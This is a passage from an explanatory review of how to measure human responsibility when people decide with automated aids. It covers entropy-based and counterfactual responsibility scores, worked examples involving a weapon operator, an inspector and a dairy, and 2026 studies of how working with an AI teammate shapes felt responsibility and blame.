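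The aid's alarm alone makes a signal 72% likely, and the person's observation alone makes it 1% likely. Together they make it 8% likely. The combined estimate is a distance of 0.58 from the aid's estimate and 0.16 from the person's. The person's share is therefore 0.58/0.74, or 79%. The person supplied most of the information despite being the poorer detector, because this observation was strong evidence of noise.

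The 79% depends on how informative the evidence was, not on how the person used it. Someone who saw the same value but obeyed the alarm would also get 79%. A person who looks carefully at a case that could equally well be signal or noise has a share of 0, because the observation doesn't change the aid's estimate. A person who never looks also has a share of 0, so a low share doesn't rule out carelessness.

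### Whether the decision was reasonable

The other single-event measure, which Douer and Meyer call reasonability, concerns the action itself. They calculate the expected value U of each possible action, given everything the person knew at the time, and compare the chosen action with the best one:

Reasonability = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best).

In the example, correct decisions earn 10 points, accepting noise loses 10 and rejecting a signal loses 20. With an 8% chance of a signal, the expected value of rejecting is 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points, and that of accepting is −8.4. The person rejected, which was the better choice, so the action's reasonability is 1, even though it turned out badly. Accepting would have had a reasonability of e^−16, which is practically zero.

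Most scores are close to 0 or 1. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the exponential function, and they give one near-tie in which the slightly worse action still scores 78%. The scores also depend on the unit of payoff, which they do not discuss. If every payoff in the example were a tenth as large, accepting would score 20% instead of almost 0. In the dairy, the operator climbed the ladder to check a doubtful alert, which cost about 737 shekels more on average than flushing. His reasonability is zero if the investigator enters the costs in shekels and 48% if they are in thousands of shekels. Only a score of 1 is independent of the unit, because changing the unit does not change which action is best.

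| Measure | What it describes | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average responsibility | How poorly the system's output predicts the person's actions over many cases | A log of outputs and actions from a stable period |
| Information share | How much the person's own observation added in one case | What the person saw and the system showed, how common signals are, the system's error rates, and how typical the observation is of signals and of noise |
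| Reasonability | How close the chosen action was to the best one | The same, plus the value of every outcome in a fixed unit |

Some of this information will be hard to find. An investigator can measure a rejected part again but can't recover a bank employee's impression of a transaction. Douer and Meyer say ordinary statistics are inadequate for rare malfunctions because there are too few past cases, yet their single-event measures need the system's error rates, which also come from past cases. The investigator also has to decide whose payoffs to use. Douer and Meyer use those of the person who made the decision, so an employee who cared only about keeping their job could score 1 for a choice that was bad for the bank and its customers.

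### Degree of responsibility

The usual legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when a harm has several sufficient causes. In the London siege described earlier, three marksmen each inflicted a wound that could have killed the barrister by itself. If any one of the marksmen had not fired, the barrister would still have died, so by this test none of their shots caused his death.

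*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl that avoids this result. An investigator writes down the relevant events as variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. An action is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either in the actual situation or in a suitably altered one. In the altered situation, the outcome must still occur if the action is unchanged. Richard Wright's NESS test gives lawyers a similar remedy by defining a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two definitions.

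Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a score:

degree of responsibility = 1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the person's action. If the action is not a cause at all, the score is 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote was decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. If the result was 11–0, five other people would have had to vote differently before one person's vote could decide it, so each voter scores 1/6.

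In the siege, each marksman scores 1/3, because the other two would have had to hold their fire for his shot to make the difference. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the barrister scores 1, because the marksmen would not have fired if he had not aimed his gun at them. The scores can add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed total, and several people can be fully responsible for the same outcome. Lagnado and colleagues compare this with murder sentences, which are not shorter merely because there were several murderers.

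The score depends on which variables are in the model and which changes the investigator allows. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, two children with perfect aim throw rocks at a bottle, and the girl's rock breaks it just before the boy's would have. She scores 1 if the investigator allows a change in which the boy's throw misses, but 1/2 if the investigator rules this out as unrealistic.

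Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can use either what a person actually believed or what they should have known. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure.

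### Pivotality and criticality

Lagnado and colleagues tested whether people judge responsibility in this way. They call an action pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome, and treat Chockler and Halpern's score as a measure of how close an action came to being pivotal. They suspected that people also consider criticality, which is how important a person seems to the outcome before anyone acts.

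Their simplest model of criticality gives a team member a score of 1 if the team cannot succeed without them. If success by any one of several members would be enough, those members divide the 1 equally. Lagnado and colleagues also give a version for uncertain situations:

criticality = 1 − p(team succeeds | member fails) / p(team succeeds | member succeeds).

In their online experiment, 40 participants judged teams in a game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times, and the rules determined which players had to succeed for the team to win. Participants first rated how critical player A was under different rules. They then saw results and rated A's responsibility for them on a scale from 0 to 100.

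Pivotality and criticality each affected A's average rating when the other stayed the same. In one set of lost games with the same rules, the rating was 48 if two other players' results would have had to change to make A pivotal, and 58 if only one would have had to. In the two games in which A was pivotal, the ratings were 82 and 90. With pivotality unchanged, rules that made A's success indispensable raised A's rating from 31 to 54 in one comparison and from 25 to 66 in another.

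When all four players failed, the two considerations supported opposite predictions. If one success would have been enough to win, A was pivotal and had a degree of responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, A's degree of responsibility was only 1/4, because A's success would have won the game only if the other three had also succeeded. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible in the game where all four had to succeed. Across all situations, Chockler and Halpern's score alone correlated with participants' ratings at 0.77, and a weighted combination of the score and criticality correlated at 0.90.

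An earlier experiment by the same three researchers ruled out the simpler idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. The blame participants gave one player depended on which teammate had succeeded, even when the number of failures was the same. This evidence comes from games with clear rules, in which every player was human and none could overrule the others.

### One false alarm, several scores

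The weapon operator from the earlier calculation has a d' of 1 and an aid with a d' of 2.3. Suppose the aid gives a false alarm for an object that looks to the operator like average noise. The alarm alone makes a target 82% likely, and the operator's observation alone makes it 29% likely. Together they make it 74% likely. The operator therefore authorises the attack, and the system hits something that wasn't a target.

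| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Operator's average responsibility, with the best use of the aid | 12% |
| Operator's information share | 18% |
| Reasonability of authorising the attack | 100% |
| Operator's degree of responsibility for the harm | 1 |
| Aid's degree of responsibility for the harm | 1 |
| Operator's degree of blame for the harm | 0.26 |

The operator's degree of responsibility is 1 because aborting would have prevented the attack. The aid's is also 1 because, without its alarm, the probability of a target would have been only 5% and the operator would have held fire. The operator's degree of blame is 0.26 because the operator knew there was a 26% chance of attacking a non-target. If the operator had aborted, the degree of blame for missing a target would have been 0.74.

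The 12% and the 1 do not conflict because they depend on different comparisons. The degree of responsibility is 1 because this attack would not have happened if the operator had pressed the other button. The 12% is closer to a comparison between the operator and a wire connecting the alarm directly to the trigger. The wire would also have carried out this attack, and its actions on other objects would seldom have differed from the operator's.

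The two measures differ most for the operator in the isolated room, who has an average responsibility of 0 but a degree of responsibility of 1 for every shot. The same is true of the contrarian, who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends.

But we can learn little from the counterfactual score about how people and machines share decisions. Anyone with the final say scores 1 for every outcome that depended on their choice, whether they studied the evidence or pressed the button by accident. The aid's score varies more. If the object had looked so much like a target that the operator would have attacked it without an alarm, the alarm would not have been pivotal. The aid would then score 1/2 if the investigator treats the object's appearance as changeable, and 0 if the investigator treats it as fixed.

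### Several agents acting in sequence

In the weapon example, one alarm leads to one decision. When people and machines act repeatedly, an early action also changes what others do later. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses stories about poison to show how this can make the standard definitions give wrong results.

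In one story, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. A standard version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

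In another story, an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity and would otherwise have done so at the second. Chockler and Halpern's method gives this assassin a score of 1/2, because preventing the death would also have required changing a later action. An assassin with no backup plan scores 1, so the more determined killer appears less responsible. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose scoring methods under which nobody can lower their own score by planning further harmful actions. They also count an action as part of a cause only if the person would have had the same information at that point in the imagined version of events. In simulated card games, the largest total change these corrections made to the players' scores ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

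*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies counterfactual analysis to a clinician and an AI system in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the AI system recommended a treatment, which the clinician could override. In one case where treatment failed, the clinician accepted a recommendation for mechanical ventilation at step 10. Overriding it with drugs that raise blood pressure would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success.

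About 54% of this effect would have come through changes in the patient's condition, and the rest through what the clinician and the AI system did afterwards. The researchers divided the rest between them using the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages what each party adds to every possible combination of the others. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these shares add up to the whole effect. They suggest that a clinician could be expected to foresee how a patient will respond but not how an unfamiliar AI system will. On that assumption, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame for the action at step 10 instead of all of it.

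The simulations also produced a result similar to the entropy measure's. The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI system, the less of an action's effect came through the clinician's later decisions. That share fell to zero for a clinician who never overrode the system.

These calculations require a model of how the patient, the clinician and the AI system would have behaved if events had gone differently. Different models can fit the same records equally well and still give different predictions of that behavior. The 73.5% is therefore an illustration from one simulated case, and a hospital inquiry would have to justify its model before relying on any percentage calculated from it.

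### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. M. C. Elish applied the term to operators, because the blame they absorb protects the automated system and the organisations behind it. Douer and Meyer hope their measures can help by showing how little an operator contributed to the event.

A counterfactual inquiry could create a moral crumple zone if it stopped at the operator, who acts last and is easy to identify. The finding that the harm would not have happened without the operator's action is usually correct, but the same test may also identify the designers who set the aid's threshold, or the manager who gave the operator ten seconds to decide. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so finding these people fully responsible does not lower the operator's score.

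People's intuitions about criticality may add to the problem. The operator's decision is indispensable for a good outcome, so the operator's criticality is 1. An onlooker who assumes that a competent operator would catch any error by the aid will consider the aid hardly critical. But in the weapon example, the best possible operator makes the right decision in only 7.4% of the cases that the aid gets wrong, and in 99.3% of those it gets right. By Lagnado and colleagues' formula for uncertain situations, the aid's criticality is therefore 1 − 0.074/0.993, or about 0.93. Someone who knew these figures would have little reason to hold only the operator responsible. Lagnado and colleagues have not tested this prediction for automated aids.

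Halpern also reviews a refinement of his definition that accounts for how typical events are, because typicality affects people's causal judgments. If false alarms are rare and operators routinely follow alarms, the false alarm would probably be the stronger candidate for the cause under this refinement, because it is the unusual event.

### What a low score could establish in court

Douer and Meyer describe several legal standards that a measure of responsibility might have to meet. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court generally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, and it awards damages either in full or not at all. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility, a court can instead divide the damages according to each party's contribution.

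An average responsibility of 12% does not fit any of these standards. Comparing it with a 50% threshold would be a mistake, because it is not the probability that the operator caused the harm. In the weapon example, the operator's decision was certainly a cause. The figure also does not mean that the operator should pay 12% of the damages and the manufacturer 88%, because the entropy measure does not assign the remaining 88% to anyone.

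A low theoretical value could still be useful evidence, because it would mean that even a well-trained operator who made the best use of the aid would nearly always have followed it. This would weaken a claim that any competent person would have noticed the error, and would be relevant to a case against an organisation that had presented the operator as its main safeguard. A low measured value is weaker evidence, because it could come from sensible reliance on a good aid or from inattention.

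Reasonability is more relevant to the operator's own conduct than the other two measures are. A score of 1 would support the argument that the decision was right given the available evidence, whatever its result. But the calculation uses only the information the operator had, so an operator who ignored the display and obeyed the alarm could also score 1. To account for negligence, a court would need a second calculation with the information a careful operator would have had. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for their doctor and note that the lawyers would then argue over which state of knowledge should count.

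None of the scores could have determined whether the UBS executives should resign. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating how much an employee contributed to the decision to ignore the warning, and how reasonable that decision was, but they do not attempt the calculation. The result would concern the employee who handled the warning, whereas the chief executive had role responsibility for how the bank dealt with its warnings, even if he never saw this one.

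## Decisions that change over time and with context

Douer and Meyer measure responsibility either as an average over many cases or for a single event, but much real work lies between the two. During a shift in a control room, the operator handles both routine and unusual cases and gets tired, and engineers occasionally replace the software. The average assumes that abilities and conditions stay the same, and it does not account for how long a decision takes.

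### One score for two kinds of work

Suppose an inspector handles 1,000 parts, half of them defective. For the 950 standard parts, the inspector always follows the aid's light. The other 50 are prototypes that the aid can't classify, so its light is red or green at random. The inspector measures every prototype by hand and classifies them all correctly.

The inspector's ResQu value is 0% for the standard parts and 100% for the prototypes, where the light doesn't help predict the inspector's choices. If the light is red for half the parts of each kind, the inspector goes against it on about 25 parts in total, and the ResQu value for all parts together is 17%.

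A second inspector tries to follow the light every time but presses the wrong button on 25 random parts, and also scores 17%. The first inspector does the work that the aid cannot do, while the second mostly adds mistakes. Scoring the two kinds of part separately distinguishes the inspectors, because the second scores about 17% on both.

The reverse can happen when automation takes over only in certain conditions, as in a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver does nearly all the braking over a year, so their average responsibility is close to 100%. But they contribute nothing to the emergency stops, which are the ones an accident investigator would ask about.

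A similar problem arises in causal inference with the average treatment effect, which summarises an intervention's effect across all cases. According to *When Causal Dynamics Matter*, this average can mislead when an intervention changes the system's causal structure.

### The aid's influence at each moment

Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, propose a model for decisions in which the relevant quantities change over time. They apply it to a choice between two categories, like the one in the weapon example. They use causation strength instead of entropy. Causation strength is, broadly, how much difference a cause makes to its effect. They calculate how strongly the automation influences the person, and derive the person's causal responsibility from that.

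The weapon example can show how such a calculation works. The figures below come from the signal detection model of the earlier sections, not from Saad and Meyer's test case, and they use the simplest formula for causal strength:

influence = p(operator engages | aid shows "target") − p(operator engages | aid shows "noise"),

with the operator's own evidence the same in both terms. If the evidence falls between a rational operator's two cutoffs, the operator attacks after an alarm and holds fire after silence, so the influence is 1. If the evidence falls outside them, the operator does the same thing either way and the influence is 0. The average influence is therefore the proportion of objects for which the evidence falls between the cutoffs.

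Now suppose an object is approaching and the operator's picture of it gets clearer. The aid's d' stays at 2.3, while the operator's rises from 0.7 to 2.3. In each row of the table, the operator's d' covers everything the operator has seen so far.

| Operator's d' | Correct without the aid | Average influence of the aid | Theoretical responsibility (ResQu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64% | 99% | 2% |
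| 1.0 | 69% | 92% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 69% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 46% | 42% |
| 2.3 | 87% | 36% | 47% |

At first, the aid's output determines almost every decision. By the end, it affects the decision for only about one object in three, although the aid is as good as before.

Saad and Meyer report the same dependence on both the person and the aid. An aid needs high detection sensitivity to influence people significantly, but no aid is likely to move a highly sensitive person from their original position. In the weapon example, an operator who forms a view before seeing the good aid's output should then change it for 34 objects in 100 if the operator's d' is 1, but for only 12 if it is 2.3. With an aid whose d' is 1, the figures are 24 and 7.

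Measuring influence this way also avoids some odd results of the entropy measure. The good aid has zero influence on an operator who is never wrong, because a different output would not have changed any of the operator's choices. Its influence is −1 on the contrarian and 1 on an operator who always obeys, although both have a ResQu value of zero.

The disadvantage is that an ordinary log lacks the data for this comparison, because it records one output and one choice for each object but not what the operator would have done after the other output. In a laboratory, a researcher can find this out by showing similar items with different lights, or by asking for a judgment before and after the advice. An investigator who has only the log needs a model of how the operator decides, and the calculated influence is only as reliable as that model.

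### The responsibility cliff

As an operator tires, they move from the bottom of the table to the top. Saad and Meyer warn that the automation's influence, and the responsibility derived from it, are sensitive to changes in a person's ability to detect signals, whether from fatigue or other causes. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff" and want designers and regulators to take it into account.

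In the weapon example, theoretical responsibility falls steeply, but not all at once, as the operator's d' declines. It falls by about 4 points when d' goes from 2.3 to 2.0, and from 31% to 12% when d' goes from 1.5 to 1.0. A manufacturer who tested the system only with rested operators could therefore report a human share of responsibility that is much too high for the last hours of a night shift.

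Douer and Meyer suggest that exact sensitivities are often unnecessary and that the ratio of the aid's sensitivity to the person's may be enough. This works when the aid is several times as sensitive as its operator. But on the steep part of the slope, an analyst who estimates the operator's d' as 1.5 when it is really 1 will report more than twice the correct value.

An operator's responsibility can drop sharply with little loss in performance. When the operator's d' falls from 1.5 to 1.0, the proportion of correct decisions made with the aid falls from 89% to 88% if the operator notices the change and relies more on the aid.

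A tired operator may well not notice that their ability has dropped. Suppose the operator keeps the cutoffs that were right for a d' of 1.5, about 1.3 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. The ResQu value calculated from this operator's choices would be 32%, almost the same as before, but the operator now makes only 87.0% of decisions correctly, slightly fewer than the aid would make alone. The operator's interventions, which used to be useful, are now excessive, and a supervisor who watched only the responsibility score would see nothing unusual. Comparing the score with a theoretical value for the operator's *current* ability would reveal the problem, but this requires testing the operator during the shift.

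### Early decisions and limited time

The table assumes that the operator reconsiders the choice whenever new evidence arrives. In the experiment reported in *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made a series of decisions in interdependent stages, with output from a decision support system. They largely followed the rules of a rational decision-maker, but mostly made up their minds in the first stage.

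If the weapon operator did this, the first row of the table would apply to the whole event, and the operator's responsibility for the attack would be about 2%, however clear the object became later. An analyst who averaged the five rows would get 27%, even though nothing in the last four stages affected the choice. When a person settles on an answer therefore matters at least as much as how good their evidence eventually becomes. A designer who wants the operator to contribute more could wait to ask for a decision until the evidence is good, if the situation allows it.

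The participants also based their decisions on how accurate they thought the support system was, which did not always match its real accuracy. This agrees with the sorting experiments, where students mistook an unusual threshold for poor detection. The dynamic model can therefore give a wrong value for the aid's influence on a real person if it uses the aid's measured sensitivity. To predict behaviour, an analyst needs the person's own estimate of the aid's accuracy, and may need a new estimate at each stage.

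Using the support system typically made participants take longer to decide. Douer and Meyer propose that later versions of the ResQu measure account for time by using rates of information transmission and including the limit on how much information a person can process.

Two ways of working can rank differently when the operator's contribution is measured per hour rather than as a share. Suppose an operator who spends a minute on each object has a d' of 2.3. Once the aid's output is known, the remaining uncertainty about the operator's choice is 0.46 bits per object, or about 27 bits an hour. If the operator spends only half a minute and the d' falls to 1.5, the remaining uncertainty is 0.30 bits per object but about 36 bits an hour. The operator's share falls from 47% to 31%, while the hourly contribution rises by a third. The proportion of correct decisions falls from 93% to 89%, so the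 faster pace makes sense only if the extra objects would otherwise get no human attention.

### Who knows the context

The calculation that gave the dairy operator zero responsibility did not account for when an alert came. A rough calculation shows how much more suspicious the operator should be of an alert that comes soon after a refill.

A container holds milk for about four hours, so roughly one false alert in eight should come within half an hour of a refill. Suppose that only one true alert in 10,000 comes that early. The factory has 3,888 true alerts and one false alert a month, so an early alert would be false about 24% of the time. Flushing the container at once would then cost 1,226 shekels on average, and climbing the ladder to check it first would cost 568, so the operator should check first.

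Early alerts of this kind would occur only about once in two months, too rarely to affect the overall responsibility value much. For these alerts alone, the value depends on whether the system or the operator supplies the information about the refill. If the system records the time of the refill, the clock and the sensor together determine what a rational operator does, and the operator adds nothing. If only the operator remembers the refill, the decision to check comes from the operator's own knowledge.

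The same question arises for the inspector with the prototypes. An observer who knows only the colour of the light gets a value of 17%. One who also knows which parts are prototypes has less uncertainty left. With C for the context, that uncertainty is

H(X|Y,C) = Σ p(c) H(X|Y, C = c).

Here it is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.05 bits. The full entropy of the inspector's choice is 1 bit, so the inspector's share is now 5%.

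Either figure can be correct, depending on what the aid recorded. The original formula subtracts everything that the automation measured, so 5% is right if the aid recorded the type of part. If only the inspector could recognise a prototype, doing so was part of the inspector's contribution, and an analyst who treats the type as given fails to count it.

Knowing more about the context can lower the remaining uncertainty about the operator's choices or leave it the same, but never raise it. An analyst who keeps subdividing the log will therefore see the operator's share of responsibility shrink. If each category contains only one decision, the category predicts every choice perfectly and the share is zero. A company could add categories to show that its operator had hardly any responsibility, or merge them to show the opposite. To prevent this, an investigator could require the analyst to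 fix the categories before looking at the choices.

Contexts can also differ in several respects at once. In the vignette study *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, participants read one of three accounts of a legal decision with a fictional human reviewer (100 retained records per account). They held the reviewer more responsible when the AI served only as an information aid than when its role was larger. But the accounts also described the reviewer's authority and ability to inspect, revise and override the advice, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the AI's role. Calculated responsibility values have the same weakness. If a hospital's night shift has tired doctors, sicker patients and an older version of the software, calculating a separate value for nights does not show which of these made the difference.

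### More numbers and more data

Douer and Meyer's weapon calculation needs four inputs when the operator and designers have the same priorities: two sensitivities, the proportion of targets and a ratio of payoffs. An analyst who divides the work into four contexts and five stages may need up to 80 inputs, four for each of the 20 combinations. Many inputs may be the same across combinations, but the analyst has to justify treating them as the same.

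Calculating the scores from observed choices avoids most of these assumptions but requires far more records. A rational operator whose d' is 1 would overrule the good aid only about ten times in 640 decisions, a small number for estimating how often this happens. Getting the same number of overrides in each of 20 combinations would take 12,800 decisions. The log is usually divided to examine rare contexts, which have the fewest cases.

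A reasonable compromise is to separate only the contexts where the aid's accuracy or the operator's authority clearly differs. For the inspector, this means separating standard parts from prototypes. Even 50 prototypes are enough to show that the inspector's choices on them do not follow the light.

### Learning and software updates

A software update can change a person's score even when the person has changed nothing. Suppose the inspector has a d' of 1 and works optimally with an aid whose d' is also 1, which gives a responsibility of 69%. Engineers then replace the aid with one whose d' is 2.3, without telling the inspector.

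| | Responsibility | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Old aid, best cutoffs | 69% | 74% |
| New aid, old cutoffs | 57% | 84% |
| New aid, best cutoffs | 12% | 88% |

The score falls by 12 points on the first morning because the better aid agrees with the inspector more often. It falls by another 45 points if the inspector learns how good the new aid is. An investigator who does not know when the aid was updated could mistake the first drop for growing dependence on the aid, even though the inspector is using the same cutoffs as before.

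Pooling the records from before and after the update makes this worse. If the inspector adjusts at once and the log covers equal numbers of parts from each period, the combined share is 47%. The inspector's share was not 47% in either period. The combined value also differs from the mean of 69% and 12%, because an observer who doesn't know which aid was in use faces additional uncertainty.

An analyst can start a new calculation at the date of an update, but learning is gradual and has no such date. In their laboratory work, Douer and Meyer left out the data from before learning had subsided. That approach is less suitable for an inquiry, because the harm under investigation may have occurred while staff were still getting used to a new system, in the period that would be left out.

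The values may also never settle. If a vendor updates the aid every month and staff need six weeks to learn how good each version is, the conditions for using the average are never met. A dynamic model such as Saad and Meyer's could still give a value for a particular week, but the vendor would have to measure the sensitivity of every version, and the employer would have to find out how accurate staff believed the aid was that week.

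## Felt and moral responsibility when people work with AI

When the conditions for calculating responsibility keep changing, researchers can still ask people how responsible someone is. Four groups published studies of this kind in 2026, but none had a calculated value to compare the answers with. In two studies, people felt less responsible or less in control because of an artificial system. In another, people took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. In the fourth, blame rose or fell depending on who had decided to do the harm.

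The studies also measure different things. Felt control is an experience during a task, perceived causation is a judgment about what caused an event, and moral blame is the further judgment that somebody did wrong. A driver whose brakes fail without warning may feel no control, agree that they caused the collision and reject any blame. The question "Were you responsible?" could refer to any of the three.

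### One action to choose from

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analysed the answers of 274 online participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flights. Late in each flight the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing at once, and participants had seven seconds to choose. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one.

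In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for that crash.

Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The published test statistics imply that the number of options accounts for 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers, compared with 21% for questions about causing or being able to prevent the crash and 7% for questions about foreseeing and understanding it. The one-option group did not clearly assign more responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly with the number of options, which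 explains only 4% of the variation in ratings of the AI system.

Participants could not have prevented the last crash, so having more options did not give them more influence over it. But those who chose among several plausible actions could believe that another would have worked, while those with only one action had no alternative to regret. This belief probably explains the difference in felt responsibility.

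Participants with one option made much better decisions in the first nine flights than the other three groups, because they could fail only by selecting nothing. A rough estimate from *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer report on the same experiment, is that the other groups chose correctly in a third to a half of cases at first and in about 60% by the ninth flight. Participants with six options started about 15 percentage points below those with two, but the differences between these three groups over all nine flights were not significant.

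The experimenters kept the incorrect actions that people in a previous study had chosen most often, so the AI mainly removed mistakes that few participants would have made. This may explain why cutting six actions to two helped so little.

Faas and colleagues infer that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that designers might then offer pseudo-choices, which look like alternatives but cannot solve the problem. The option to reject every action was probably a pseudo-choice, and participants chose it in fewer than 2% of decisions. They also ask whether oversight should require a human if performance improves only when the human has no meaningful choice.

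The experiment supports the inference about meaningful choice only for options that people find tempting. If a system offered one sensible action and one absurd one, its users might feel no more responsible than people with a single button. The ratings also do not establish Faas and colleagues' suggestion that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. Participants rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", which could mean only that the system caused the crash, as a storm might. The questionnaire had a separate item on blame, but the paper reports no results for it.

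Participants with only one option also felt more restricted as they gained practice. After the first flight, they rated their autonomy at most half a point below the other groups on a seven-point scale. After the fifth, the gap was between 0.7 and 1 point. They also found the task less meaningful. Among participants with a choice, the rate of correct decisions was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of perceived autonomy. But participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than feeling autonomous having improved their decisions.

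### A virtual partner able to act

Unlike the drone task, where the AI limited what people could do, *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) gave people a partner without limiting their options. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if nobody stopped it. They worked alone in some blocks and with "Bobby" in others. Bobby was a smiling avatar that they knew to be artificial and that could also stop the circle. A program made Bobby act in 30% of trials, and only when the circle was already large.

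After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The study also measured agency implicitly, without asking about it directly. It used temporal binding, the tendency to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. A tone sounded at the key press, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought this interval had lasted. A lower ratio of reproduced to actual time means stronger binding.

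| | Control, experiment 1 | Control, experiment 2 | Time ratio, experiment 1 | Time ratio, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watches | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The analysis covers 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, and includes only trials in which the participant stopped the circle. People therefore felt less control over results that they had produced themselves. The standardised difference (d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations) was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. Binding became stronger instead of weaker, with d values of 0.24 and 0.28.

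The evidence for lower control is much better than the evidence for stronger binding. The binding data are only two to three times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. The second experiment shows that control fell because Bobby could act, since control did not change significantly when Bobby only watched. Binding was not significantly stronger when Bobby could act than when Bobby only watched, so the experiment does not show the same for binding.

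*The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) reports Le's explanation that people think about what the partner might do, and that this interferes with their own decision. On this account, binding grows because an unconscious process separates people's own actions from the partner's.

But stronger binding may not mean that people unconsciously felt more responsible. Le and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found similar binding for involuntary movements and for chains of events without any intentional action. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) used a virtual hand and found that removing a short break reversed an effect on people's ratings but not on binding. Ratings and binding seem to draw on different information.

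Earlier results with computer partners also conflict with the new one. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes a study by Obhi and Hall in which no binding occurred with a computer partner, even when participants knew they had caused the tone themselves. Until researchers can explain the conflict, the control rating is the safer of the two results to rely on.

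Neither experiment had a human partner for comparison. Three experiments in a thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, varied whether participants believed their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Participants reported less control when they had a partner, whichever kind they believed it was, so the drop may have little to do with AI.

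### An AI teammate or a human one

The kind of partner does seem to matter for responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about an employee who processed bank loans in a two-member team with either a colleague or an AI system. The employee was the participant in some versions and somebody else in others. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but the text did not reveal which member had made it.

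Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100. The table gives the employee's share.

| Employee and mistake | Human teammate | AI teammate | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discriminatory lending (study 1) | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Another person, falsified financial data (study 2) | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Another person, wrong file numbers (study 2) | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
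| Oneself, unaffordable loans (study 3) | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Oneself, discriminatory lending (study 4) | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| Another person, discriminatory lending (study 4) | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one in every comparison, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Individual answers varied considerably around these averages. For the falsified data, the standard deviation was 11 points with a human teammate and 23 with an AI, so most people split the responsibility fairly evenly between two human colleagues but not between a human and an AI.

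Nyilasy and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Autonomy.** In study 2, participants also used sliders to compare how freely the two members could act. They saw the employee as more autonomous when the teammate was an AI, and this accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect on responsibility.
- **Threat to self-worth.** People might accept blame because working with an AI makes them feel replaceable. Study 3 found no significant difference in this feeling between the two kinds of team, and people who felt more threatened took less responsibility.
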